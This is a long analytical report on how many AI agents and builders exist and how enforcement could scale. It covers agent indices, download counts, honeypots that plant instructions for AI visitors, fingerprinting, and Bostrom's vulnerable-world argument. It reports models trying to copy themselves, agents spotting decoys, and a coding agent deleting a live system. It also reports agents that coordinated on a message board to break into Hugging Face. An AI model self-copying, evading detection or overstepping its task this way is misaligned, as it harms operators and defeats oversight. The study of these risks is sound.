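The study doesn't estimate n, because the researchers told the agents which server to attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details in ways that real websites rarely do. A target also needs chips powerful enough to run the model, and few servers connected to the internet have them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

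The agents in the study were also following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously in its evaluations, but another team found that over half the models it tested tried to do so under certain operational pressures. For now, self-copying agents are limited by the number of suitable machines and the number of people who would release one. If copies became good at finding machines, one person releasing an agent would be enough for it to spread.

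### Is cost really the main limit?

Running an agent nonstop on DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about $39 a month. Hundreds of millions of people could afford that, but very few of them use an agent to attack anyone. A sceptic could therefore argue that skill, organisation and motive already limit most people more than cost does, and that further price cuts will add few dangerous builders.

Data on actual attackers partly support this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, a capable agent. But only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used a model to move through a network after breaking in, while 560 used one to develop malware, which a person can do without letting an agent act alone.

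Companies with honest aims also have trouble building products with open models. Ramakrishnan, whose own business insures AI, writes that "weights alone do not create a useful agent" and cites a survey in which 51% of teams using open models got their product into production, compared with 63% of teams using closed ones. Among the largest companies, the rates were 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones. Larger companies can pay for more chips and staff, so the shortage is probably of good tools and people who know how to run these systems.

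But skill is becoming a weaker barrier. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much the model helped and the actual or potential harm. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was already selling AI-written ransomware.

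An invented example shows why this matters for the sceptic's argument. Let

dangerous builders = N × s × w

where N is the number of people who can afford a suitable agent, s is the share of them with enough skill, and w is the share of skilled people who want to do serious harm. If N is 100 million, s is 1% and w is one in 100,000, there are 10 dangerous builders. Doubling N by cutting the price gives 20. If better agents raise s to 20% instead, there are 200.

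Falling costs may therefore still matter, even if the sceptic is right that affordability is no longer the main barrier. Each year the same $39 buys a more capable agent, which does more of the work that used to take skill or a team. But a cheaper agent doesn't give most people a motive to hurt anyone. Anthropic found that in the campaigns of 2026, people still chose the victims and decided how to profit from what their agents stole.

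## How many agents are running, and can anyone count them?

Nobody knows how many AI agents are running. Researchers have counted agent products, the tools agents use, model downloads, and attacks on decoy computers. Each count covers only part of the activity, and all of them largely omit people who run a model on their own machines.

The answer also depends on what is counted. Suppose a company sells one agent product, which can use twelve tools, to 3,000 customers, each with an account. If 500 copies are running at noon, the count could be one builder, one product, twelve tools, 3,000 accounts or 500 running agents. At midnight only 40 copies may be running, though the other numbers have not changed.

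*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on how populations of agents might grow, counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a model. Restarting an agent or moving it to another server doesn't increase the count, and copying its weights increases it only if the copy starts working. This is a sensible unit for anyone worried about uncontrolled agents, but it is hard to observe because outsiders mostly see requests, downloads and purchases.

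Companies that sell agents, and so have a commercial interest in promoting them, have forecast that there will soon be billions. These forecasts mean little without a definition of what counts as one agent, because an agent that spends four seconds sorting an email may count the same as one that runs for a month.

### Catalogues of products

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compiled the most careful catalogue, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept 30. To qualify, a product had to plan towards a broad goal with little supervision, make changes on a computer, and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming, and either attract a lot of public interest or come from a major developer.

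Thirty is therefore the number of products that met these conditions by the end of 2025, not an estimate of how many exist. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems. The new edition covers fewer because it used stricter criteria and described each product in more detail. Staufer and colleagues also mention a website that lists more than 600 agents. The 2025 edition was still the latest in June 2026, according to the AI Agent Index website.

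The Index is more useful for showing what developers disclose. Of the 30 products, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections.

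Nearly all the products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies could in principle count much of this activity. But the Index deliberately leaves out most of what small builders make. It excludes systems that companies use only internally and anything that takes programming to set up. Revolut's agent for investigating financial crime wouldn't qualify, nor would an agent the tenant in Lisbon wrote herself. The Index also doesn't include OpenClaw, which became popular just after the cut-off date.

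### Tools and model downloads

An agent that someone built at home may still use public tools, so Stein (2026) counted public tools instead of agents in *How are AI agents used?*. Stein, who works at AISI, searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for programs that offer tools to agents through MCP, the shared standard for connecting agents to tools. The searches found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unpopular projects and unrelated code left 19,388 programs offering 177,436 tools.

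The number of tools grew about 36-fold in a year, from roughly 4,900 in January 2025. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that let an agent change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of programs that let agents make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year.

These figures are difficult to turn into a number of agents. Stein found download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 programs. One user can produce many downloads by adding the same tool on each new virtual machine, and downloads of MCP's own software kits have the same problem. Tools that run on somebody else's server need no download, and private tools don't appear in the data. China accounted for only about 5% of the downloads whose location Stein could identify, but the location data come from a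 registry with mostly Western users.

Counting the tools that agents use may also become less informative. Agents increasingly use general tools, such as a web browser, which reveal little about what the agents are doing. Agents also write tools themselves. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the programs published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents start writing a new tool whenever they need one, many of those tools will never reach a public registry.

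Model download counts have similar problems. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), 85.6% of public model repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) attributes the same figures to Hugging Face's analysis of its own site. With 2.96 million repositories, that 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories.

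Despite this concentration, a regulator that monitored only a few popular pages could miss copies that other people convert to a different format and publish again. Qwen's developers published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to a format popular for running models on home computers.

Many downloads also have nothing to do with agents. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns text into lists of numbers for searching and can't run an agent, but it was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months, probably by automated systems. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, while those with more than 100 billion, which make much better agents, account for about 1%. Yet a single download of a large model can be used to run thousands of agents. Revolut's engineers all share one system, and downloading its weights may have added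 only one download to the total.

Even the basic download figures are inconsistent. In spring 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half its models had fewer than 200 downloads, and too few models have been added since then to explain the rise to 85.6%. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models in the five years to August 2025, not much more than all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone received in seven months of 2026. The reports probably define a download differently.

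The number of builders is just as uncertain. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub. One person can own many projects, and many are probably coursework. The figures make it plausible that millions of people could build an agent, but they don't measure how many have.

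### What companies can see in their own traffic

Companies that provide models, hosting or security can observe agents at work. Hugging Face publishes the share of its agent traffic that comes from each scaffold, based on a label that its software attaches to requests. In June 2026, Claude Code sent 24% of these requests and OpenAI's Codex 20%. Another 38% came from scaffolds that nobody had registered with Hugging Face. The company doesn't publish totals or count agents that contact its site without its software.

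Request counts are also a poor guide to how many people use agents. In May, a command-line agent from Cursor sent 15% of the requests but had 7% of the users. A few people running automated jobs can generate more traffic than many occasional users.

*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* describes a report by the security company Human Security, in which AI-driven traffic tripled in a year. The report covers only websites that use the company's platform, and traffic doesn't show how many agents are running, because one busy agent can visit thousands of pages. Agents are also easy to miss. Of the 30 products in the Index, only seven publish stable names and network addresses that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

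Surveys can cover agents that run out of public view. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, but only 35 gave the number of users. Fifteen of these systems had hundreds of users, and nine had between tens of thousands and more than a million daily users. According to Stein, the survey also found that 68% of those deploying agents typically allow at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Many products that companies call agents may therefore be closer to bounded services, which is encouraging for a services-based strategy. But people with something to hide are unlikely to have answered the survey.

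### Decoys for hostile agents

Researchers look for hostile agents by setting up honeypots, decoy computers that look easy to break into. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in the text that a decoy server sends to visitors. An ordinary attack program ignores the instructions, but a language model may follow them. They also measured how quickly the visitor replied, which helps distinguish a model from a person typing.

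Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months and found eight possible AI agents. By December 2025, its dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had also passed a timing test. The 14 came from only seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

Hostile agents may be more common than this test suggests. In the campaign using Claude that Anthropic caught in 2025, people had chosen the victims, so the agents had no reason to visit a random decoy. Developers also train newer models to ignore instructions hidden in text, so the test is more likely to miss agents that use those models.

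*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify an agent's model and scaffold without relying on hidden instructions. A decoy offers something valuable, such as passwords, but first requires the visitor to write a short record explaining a change to the system. Different models write these records in recognisably different ways. The decoy also delays its replies to measure how long the scaffold waits before giving up. In laboratory tests, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right scaffold out of four 92% of the time. Models told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing.

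This could show which models attackers prefer, but not necessarily how many agents there were, because two agents with the same model and scaffold would look much alike. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues describe a hacking agent that recognised common honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% once its instructions listed the signs to look for.

### Estimating agents that nobody has seen

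Two incomplete lists are sometimes enough to estimate the size of a population. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that a hosting company has a list of 400 agents, a security company has a list of 300, and 60 agents are on both. The hosting company's list contains 60 of the security company's 300 agents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all agents, then the total is 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ agents with m in common, the estimate is

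N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 640 different agents, so the formula implies that another 1,360 are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other, which is probably false for agents. A popular product that identifies itself is easy for both companies to notice, while a homemade agent is hard for either to notice. The invented population below produces the same lists but contains 2,800 agents.

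| Kind of agent | True number | On the hosting company's list | On the security company's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 800 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Hard to notice | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 2,800 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

The easily noticed agents make up most of the overlap, so each list seems to cover more of the population than it does. The estimate of 2,000 is therefore 800 too low.

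Agents that can't appear on either list are a worse problem. If another 10,000 agents run on private machines and never contact either company, neither the lists nor the estimate will change. A more complicated formula wouldn't help, because the lists contain no information about those agents. These may be the most important agents for someone planning defences to know about.

The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers mainly coding agents and the other mainly shopping agents, the overlap will be small even if each list includes nearly all agents of its main type. The overlap will also appear too small if the companies fail to recognise that two entries refer to the same agent. If they matched only 30 of the 60 shared agents, the formula would give 4,000. Matching entries reliably requires some kind of identifier.

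### Identifiers, registration and logs

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed several ways to make agents more visible, including identifiers and activity logs. An identifier lets a website, a bank or another agent know that it is dealing with an AI system, and possibly which one. Stein points to such proposals as a response to agents that are hard to tell apart from people online.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, one of the products in the Index, already has a basic version. It attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website. Only someone with OpenAI's secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a public key. The signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which of the many running copies sent it. Counting the copies would require giving each one its own number, which websites could also use to follow a customer from site to site.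 Changing the numbers regularly would prevent this, but would make counting harder again.

Registration would connect an identifier to a person or company that can answer for the agent. Hugging Face runs a small voluntary register, and the maker of a scaffold can add its name by editing a public file. The unregistered share of agent requests fell from 60% in May 2026 to 38% in June and nearly a quarter in July, according to The AI Wire. Registration may explain part of the fall, but so could a change in which scaffolds people used. The label is self-declared, so a dishonest user could send a false one.

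An activity log records what an agent did, when, and with which tools. Most scaffolds already keep one while they run. If the law required operators to store these logs, investigators could reconstruct how many copies of an agent had been running and what they had done. But storing them would reduce privacy. A tenant's log, for example, would contain her lease, her letters and perhaps her bank details.

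Large companies would probably identify their agents if the law required it, but they have less reason to do so voluntarily. Websites can block agents that identify themselves, which may make the product less useful. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself, and another product in the Index is advertised as able to get past systems that block bots.

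Employers could require insiders to use registered agents, but an insider who controls the logging system could get around this. Hobbyists might comply if registration were built into popular free scaffolds, but any of them could remove it by changing the code. Criminals and spies would not register, or would register under a stolen identity.

Partial compliance would still be useful. If banks and shops accepted payments from agents only when they were registered, honest builders would have a reason to register, and investigators could concentrate on unregistered activity. But an unregistered agent that uses an ordinary browser looks like a person. Investigators would have to search for it among everyone else online, and even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag many people.

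### Looking for agents outside human control

Some agents might have no cooperative owner to register them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect such agents from public information. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, security and public-source investigation, and identifies 12 kinds of evidence.

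They give priority to three methods. The first is to collect conversations that users post online and look for signs of deception or disobedience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. The second is to search public records of internet addresses and hosting for signs that an AI system is making unexpected connections or copying itself. The third is to compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does.

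These methods differ greatly in how easy they are to use. Bollinger and colleagues rate collecting conversations as highly feasible, but detecting copies as hardly feasible unless a regulator can demand private data. Their interviewees had most confidence in watching for traffic to companies that sell access to models, since an agent that rents its model must contact such a company at every step. This method would miss the copies in Palisade's experiment, which carried their own weights. Bollinger and colleagues give round-the-clock activity a low value as a sign of a machine because it is easy to imitate.

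An agent can also cause trouble without escaping or hiding. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Its operators knew it was running, so a perfect register of agents would not have prevented this. Bollinger and colleagues think this kind of failure deserves more attention in the near term, because current agents are already capable of it.

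When they published their framework in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of an agent outside human control, so they had not tested it on one. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face has since described the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents as the first known case of an agent carrying out a sustained break-in on its own initiative. That attack could be a first test of which signs were visible from outside.

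Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Model developers and cloud companies hold many of the most useful records, so the proposal includes agreements to share data with an independent international monitoring body, which philanthropists could fund at first. This body would learn much less about an agent running entirely on its owner's hardware, and might notice the agent only when it affected someone else.

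## How fast does the enforcement task grow with the number of builders?

Even if an enforcement agency knew how many people and organisations could build a dangerous agent, it would still have to decide what rate of failure it could tolerate for each of them. That rate depends heavily on how many there are.

Let N be the number of builders and q the chance that any one of them releases a dangerous agent in a given year without the agency noticing in time. If the builders are all alike and act independently, the chance of at least one release is

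P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

because (1 − q)^N is the chance that none of them does it. Nobody has measured q, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

| Builders | Chance of at least one release in a year if q is 0.1% | Highest q that keeps this chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00005%, or 1 in 2 million |

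Even 5% a year is not a strict standard, since it adds up to a 40% chance over ten years.

When q is small, P depends almost entirely on N × q, so if there are ten times as many builders, the failure rate must be ten times lower to keep P the same. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people could make a pathogen capable of ending it. The median wait for the first release is about 0.7 / (N × q) years. If a million people had the means, q would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1% over ten years, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

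Growth in N shortens the wait dramatically. If the median wait would be T years with a constant number of builders, and the number grows at a continuous rate r, the wait becomes

ln(1 + r·T) / r

If the number of builders stays at ten and q is 0.1%, the median wait is 69 years. If falling costs multiply the number of builders by six every year, as in the earlier example, r is ln 6 and the median wait falls to 2.7 years. At the slower growth rate in that example, a factor of about 2.4 a year, it is 4.6 years.

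The agency's total work can grow faster than N, because it has more builders to watch and must watch each one more closely. Suppose each builder, if left alone, has a 5% chance of a release, and each check the agency adds catches nine in ten of the releases that the previous checks missed. To keep P at about 5%, ten builders need one check each, while 100,000 builders need five each. A 10,000-fold increase in builders therefore requires a 50,000-fold increase in checks, from 10 to 500,000. The assumed catch rate is optimistic, since a fifth check will often miss the same kinds of release as the first four.

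### Builders who mean well

The formula doesn't require bad intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply it to people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of an action that any of them could take alone, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, whether it happens depends on the person who most overestimates its value.

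Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the way a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it alone. In their example, the action has a true value of −1. Each person's estimate of that value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when hardly any wild rabbits lived there. Many other people could have done the same.

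Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well because any developer with a strong model can do it and nobody can undo it. If a dozen developers honestly try to judge whether their models are safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger may publish. Checking builders for criminal motives would not prevent this.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people become more cautious when more of them could act. If good and bad actions are equally likely in advance, two people should each act only when their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and four only when it is above 1. But this requires each person to know roughly how many others there are, which builders of AI agents don't. They could vote instead if there were only a dozen of them, but not if they were 100,000 strangers. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version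 of the paper, adds that obeying national laws may only move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the action.

The same version concedes that history doesn't clearly support so much caution, since much progress came from people who defied everyone around them, such as Galileo. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, or that humanity may have been lucky with what was in effect one large bet on science. History is also a biased sample, because nobody would have survived to record an action that killed everyone.

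### Do rivals make one another more reckless?

The formula treats q as fixed, but competition could raise it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses

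s = μ / (e·n)

as long as this is below 1. Here μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and e measures how much each team hates losing. With both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The result can reverse if each team knows its own skill but not the others'. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only unskilled teams take risks in this version, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

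Later models also give conflicting results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which use inputs from a scenario rather than estimates. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets the opposite result. In his model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes them all less reckless.

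These models describe a few developers competing for a prize. A hobbyist running a downloaded AI model wins nothing by being first, so the competition models give little reason to expect q to rise with the number of hobbyists.

### Unequal builders and shared failures

Real builders differ greatly in ability and motive. For a given average q, these differences can only raise P above the formula's result, as Sotos points out, but the effect is usually small. If 100 of 1,000 builders each have a 1% chance of a release and the other 900 have none, P is 63.4%, compared with 63.2% if all 1,000 have a 0.1% chance. At the extreme, one builder who is certain to cause a release makes P 100%, even if the other 999 are harmless.

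Inequality among builders also helps the agency, because it can concentrate on the most capable ones. If only the most capable tenth could release something dangerous, each with the same q of 0.1%, P falls from 63% to about 10% for 1,000 builders but stays above 99.9% for 100,000. The benefit is also temporary, because the other nine-tenths will be able to afford the same capability later. If the number of capable builders grows sixfold a year, it will rise tenfold in about 15 months, cancelling the reduction.

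Failures are also unlikely to be independent, since many builders use the same few open-weight models and free scaffolds. Suppose that nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a flaw in a popular model gives every builder a 10% chance of a release. The average q is still 0.1%. With 1,000 builders, the yearly chance of at least one release is 1% instead of 63%, but the bad year has roughly 100 releases. If the agency assumed independence, it would therefore expect releases too often and prepare for too few at once.

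Deterrence should lower q for people who fear being caught. If 1% of builders would attempt a release and the agency stops 90% of those attempts, q is 0.1%. With 1,000 builders, deterring half of those who would try cuts P from 63% to 39%. Cutting P to 5% would require deterring 95% of them, or 99.95% if there are 100,000 builders. Threats don't prevent accidents or honest misjudgements, and they may have little effect on spies whose own government protects them. They also become less credible if N grows and the agency's budget doesn't, because each builder is then less likely to be investigated.

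### When one release is survivable

The hacking campaigns that Anthropic found in 2025 and 2026 used dangerous agents, so by that standard P has been 100% for some time. The campaigns did real damage, but most people never noticed them.

If harm is limited and repairable, the total matters more than whether it happens at all. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate it for nine kinds of cyberattack by combining four factors:

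yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In this kind of model, doubling the number of builders at most doubles the expected harm. With 100,000 builders and a q of 0.1%, about 100 would release something each year. If each caused $1 million of damage, an invented figure, the total would be $100 million. That is a very small addition to the damage from cybercrime, which Murray and colleagues cite one estimate as putting in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Society could reasonably decide to tolerate this harm and spend its money on repairs.

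Between these cases are releases that could become catastrophic but usually don't. If defences contain 99 of every 100 such releases, 100,000 builders pose about the same risk as 1,000 builders without those defences. When q is 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 63%, so containment, like prevention, would have to improve as N grows.

Whether a release spreads may depend on its size. In the simple model in *Ecology of AI Agents*, agents work together to take over computers and start more agents. Each success adds κ new agents per existing one, and a fraction μ of the population disappears in each round (this μ has nothing to do with skill). The population grows if

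p(N) > μ / κ

where N is now the number of agents and p(N) is their chance of success, which rises with N because they share discoveries. If κ is 1 and μ is 20%, ten agents with a 5% chance of success will tend to die out, while 1,000 agents with a 30% chance will multiply, even though the individual agents are no better. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned about security flaws in this way, on a message board they had created, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

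The model is deliberately crude and is not meant as a forecast. For example, it assumes that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. But if it is roughly right, a hobbyist's ten escaped agents could be harmless while a company's thousand are not, and safety tests on small groups would miss the difference.

### Finding a thousand accounts among 100 million

To lower q, the agency or the companies it regulates must find the dangerous builders. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million accounts are illicit, and that an automated test flags 99% of them and 0.1% of the rest. It correctly flags 990 accounts and wrongly flags about 100,000, so about one flag in 100 is right. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 100,000.

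Researchers have long made this argument about counterterrorism. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviews the problems with programs that search for terrorists, and *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) concludes that mass surveillance with machine learning is unlikely to identify terrorists in time to prevent attacks.

The false alarms matter more if each one takes more work to resolve. In The Intercept's *The White House Asked Social Media Companies to Look for Terrorists* (2016), Jim Harper of the Cato Institute observed that credit card companies can settle a false fraud alarm with a phone call. If a reviewer could settle each of the 101,000 flags in an hour by reading the account's requests, about 50 full-time staff could handle them all. If each flag took a week, about 2,000 would be needed.

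A second test with the same error rates would leave 980 illicit accounts and only about 100 innocent ones flagged, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. They probably would be related, because legitimate security testers behave like hackers and almost any test is likely to flag them. Repeated screening also reduces innocent people's privacy, since somebody has to examine what they write.

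The illicit accounts that the test misses may be a bigger problem. The first test misses ten, and their owners are more likely to release a dangerous agent than a typical builder, whose q is 0.1%. If each has a 10% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 65%. The test also can't flag someone who runs an open-weight model on her own machine, because she has no account.

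### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

There are only rough proxies for N. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, but acknowledged that far fewer were engineering organisms. Download and project counts for AI agents have the same weakness.

Companies that rent out models have some data on screening. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, compared with the 1.45 million the company reported for the previous six months. These bans cover any breach of Anthropic's rules, including use from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many users were dangerous.

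Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) is more informative about mistakes. In the second half of 2024, the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. The reversals were about 0.14% of bans, but many people whose accounts were wrongly banned may never have appealed. This figure is also a share of bans, whereas the false-alarm rate in the example is a share of all innocent accounts. Ban counts also can't show how many illicit accounts the company missed.

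Estimates of the damage and the number of attackers depend mostly on judgement. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how much AI would change each factor in one of their models. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

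Nobody has measured q, each builder's yearly chance of a release, or how strongly failures are correlated, and a good safety record would be only weak evidence that q is low. If 1,000 independent builders go a year without a release, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.3%. If q were 0.3%, the chance of at least one release the following year would still be 95%. Showing that q is low enough to keep the yearly chance of any release among 100,000 builders to 5% would take almost sixty years without a release by any of them.

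## What changes when enforcement must watch people rather than states?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known inspection system for a dangerous technology. It checks that countries don't turn nuclear material meant for power stations and research into bombs. Proposals for controlling AI often borrow from this system. But the IAEA deals with fewer than 200 governments, all of them known, while an AI agency might face 100,000 builders without knowing who most of them are.

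### How nuclear inspection works

In 2024 the IAEA applied its checks, called safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

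Inspection is cheap. In a statement on the agency's accounts, the EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of their regular contributions. That implies a total of around €400 million, much of which pays for other work, such as reactor safety. Even if all of it went on inspection, the cost would be about €300,000 per site.

Physics keeps the job small. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody can dig up either. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the type that bombs use, and concentrating it to weapons grade usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from a reactor and a plant that separates it from used fuel. Such plants are hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh what goes in and out of them:

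missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 519 kg, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error. If they find 495 kg, the plant has lost 25 kg, which is roughly what the IAEA thinks a country might need for a first bomb. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect a loss of that size within a month.

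This accounting doesn't work for a model's weights, because someone can copy Kimi K3 without anything going missing. AI chips are more like uranium, since they are scarce, expensive and made in few places.

Safeguards also depend on the state's cooperation. Iran suspended its cooperation after attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA stopped all inspections there in February 2026 because of the war (IAEA, 2026). By June it had inspected one power station again, but its inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed sites for almost a year and had lost track of the nuclear material there. Even so, they still knew which country and which sites they needed to check.

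### What if anyone could make a bomb?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a world without those physical barriers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

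His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't restrict access to glass and metal. Among billions of people, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, madness or greed, and others would do the same.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless one of three things changes: states' limited ability to stop people before they act, the lack of any body that can reliably make states cooperate, or the very wide range of people's motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output that lasts over a decade. None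 of the hacking campaigns run on Claude came anywhere near that level of harm.

Easy nukes are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology could also tempt a few powerful states to devastate their enemies, for instance by making a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker. It could lead millions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse form of global warming. Or it could be dangerous in a way nobody suspects, like a physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet.

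General agents could fit several of these descriptions. A hobbyist who releases an agent that can design pathogens would resemble the owner of an easy nuke, while two governments racing to build an agent would resemble states tempted by a first strike. A treaty between governments would do little about hobbyists unless each government policed its own people, and that policing would do nothing about the race between governments.

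### The device around everyone's neck

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people before they act, and governing the world more effectively. He expects the first two to be of only limited help. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, policing would have to be almost perfect, because one failure could destroy a city.

To show what this might involve, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Cameras and microphones in the tag send encrypted video and sound to computers, which look for suspicious behaviour. If they find some, a human officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. The software could blur faces and bodies to protect some privacy.

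Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its economic output if monitoring cost about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, more than 2,000 times the IAEA's regular contributions. The $140 is his estimate of a price the system might reach. A news story reposted as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* makes the figure sound like a single payment for each tag.

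| | Nuclear safeguards | Monitoring everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | About 190 states, at some 1,300 sites | About 8 billion people |
| What the enforcer looks for | Missing material and undeclared plants | Any behaviour that might precede a disaster |
| Who consents | Governments, by treaty | Perhaps a legislature, but not each person |
| Yearly cost | Less than about €400 million | About $1.1 trillion at $140 each |
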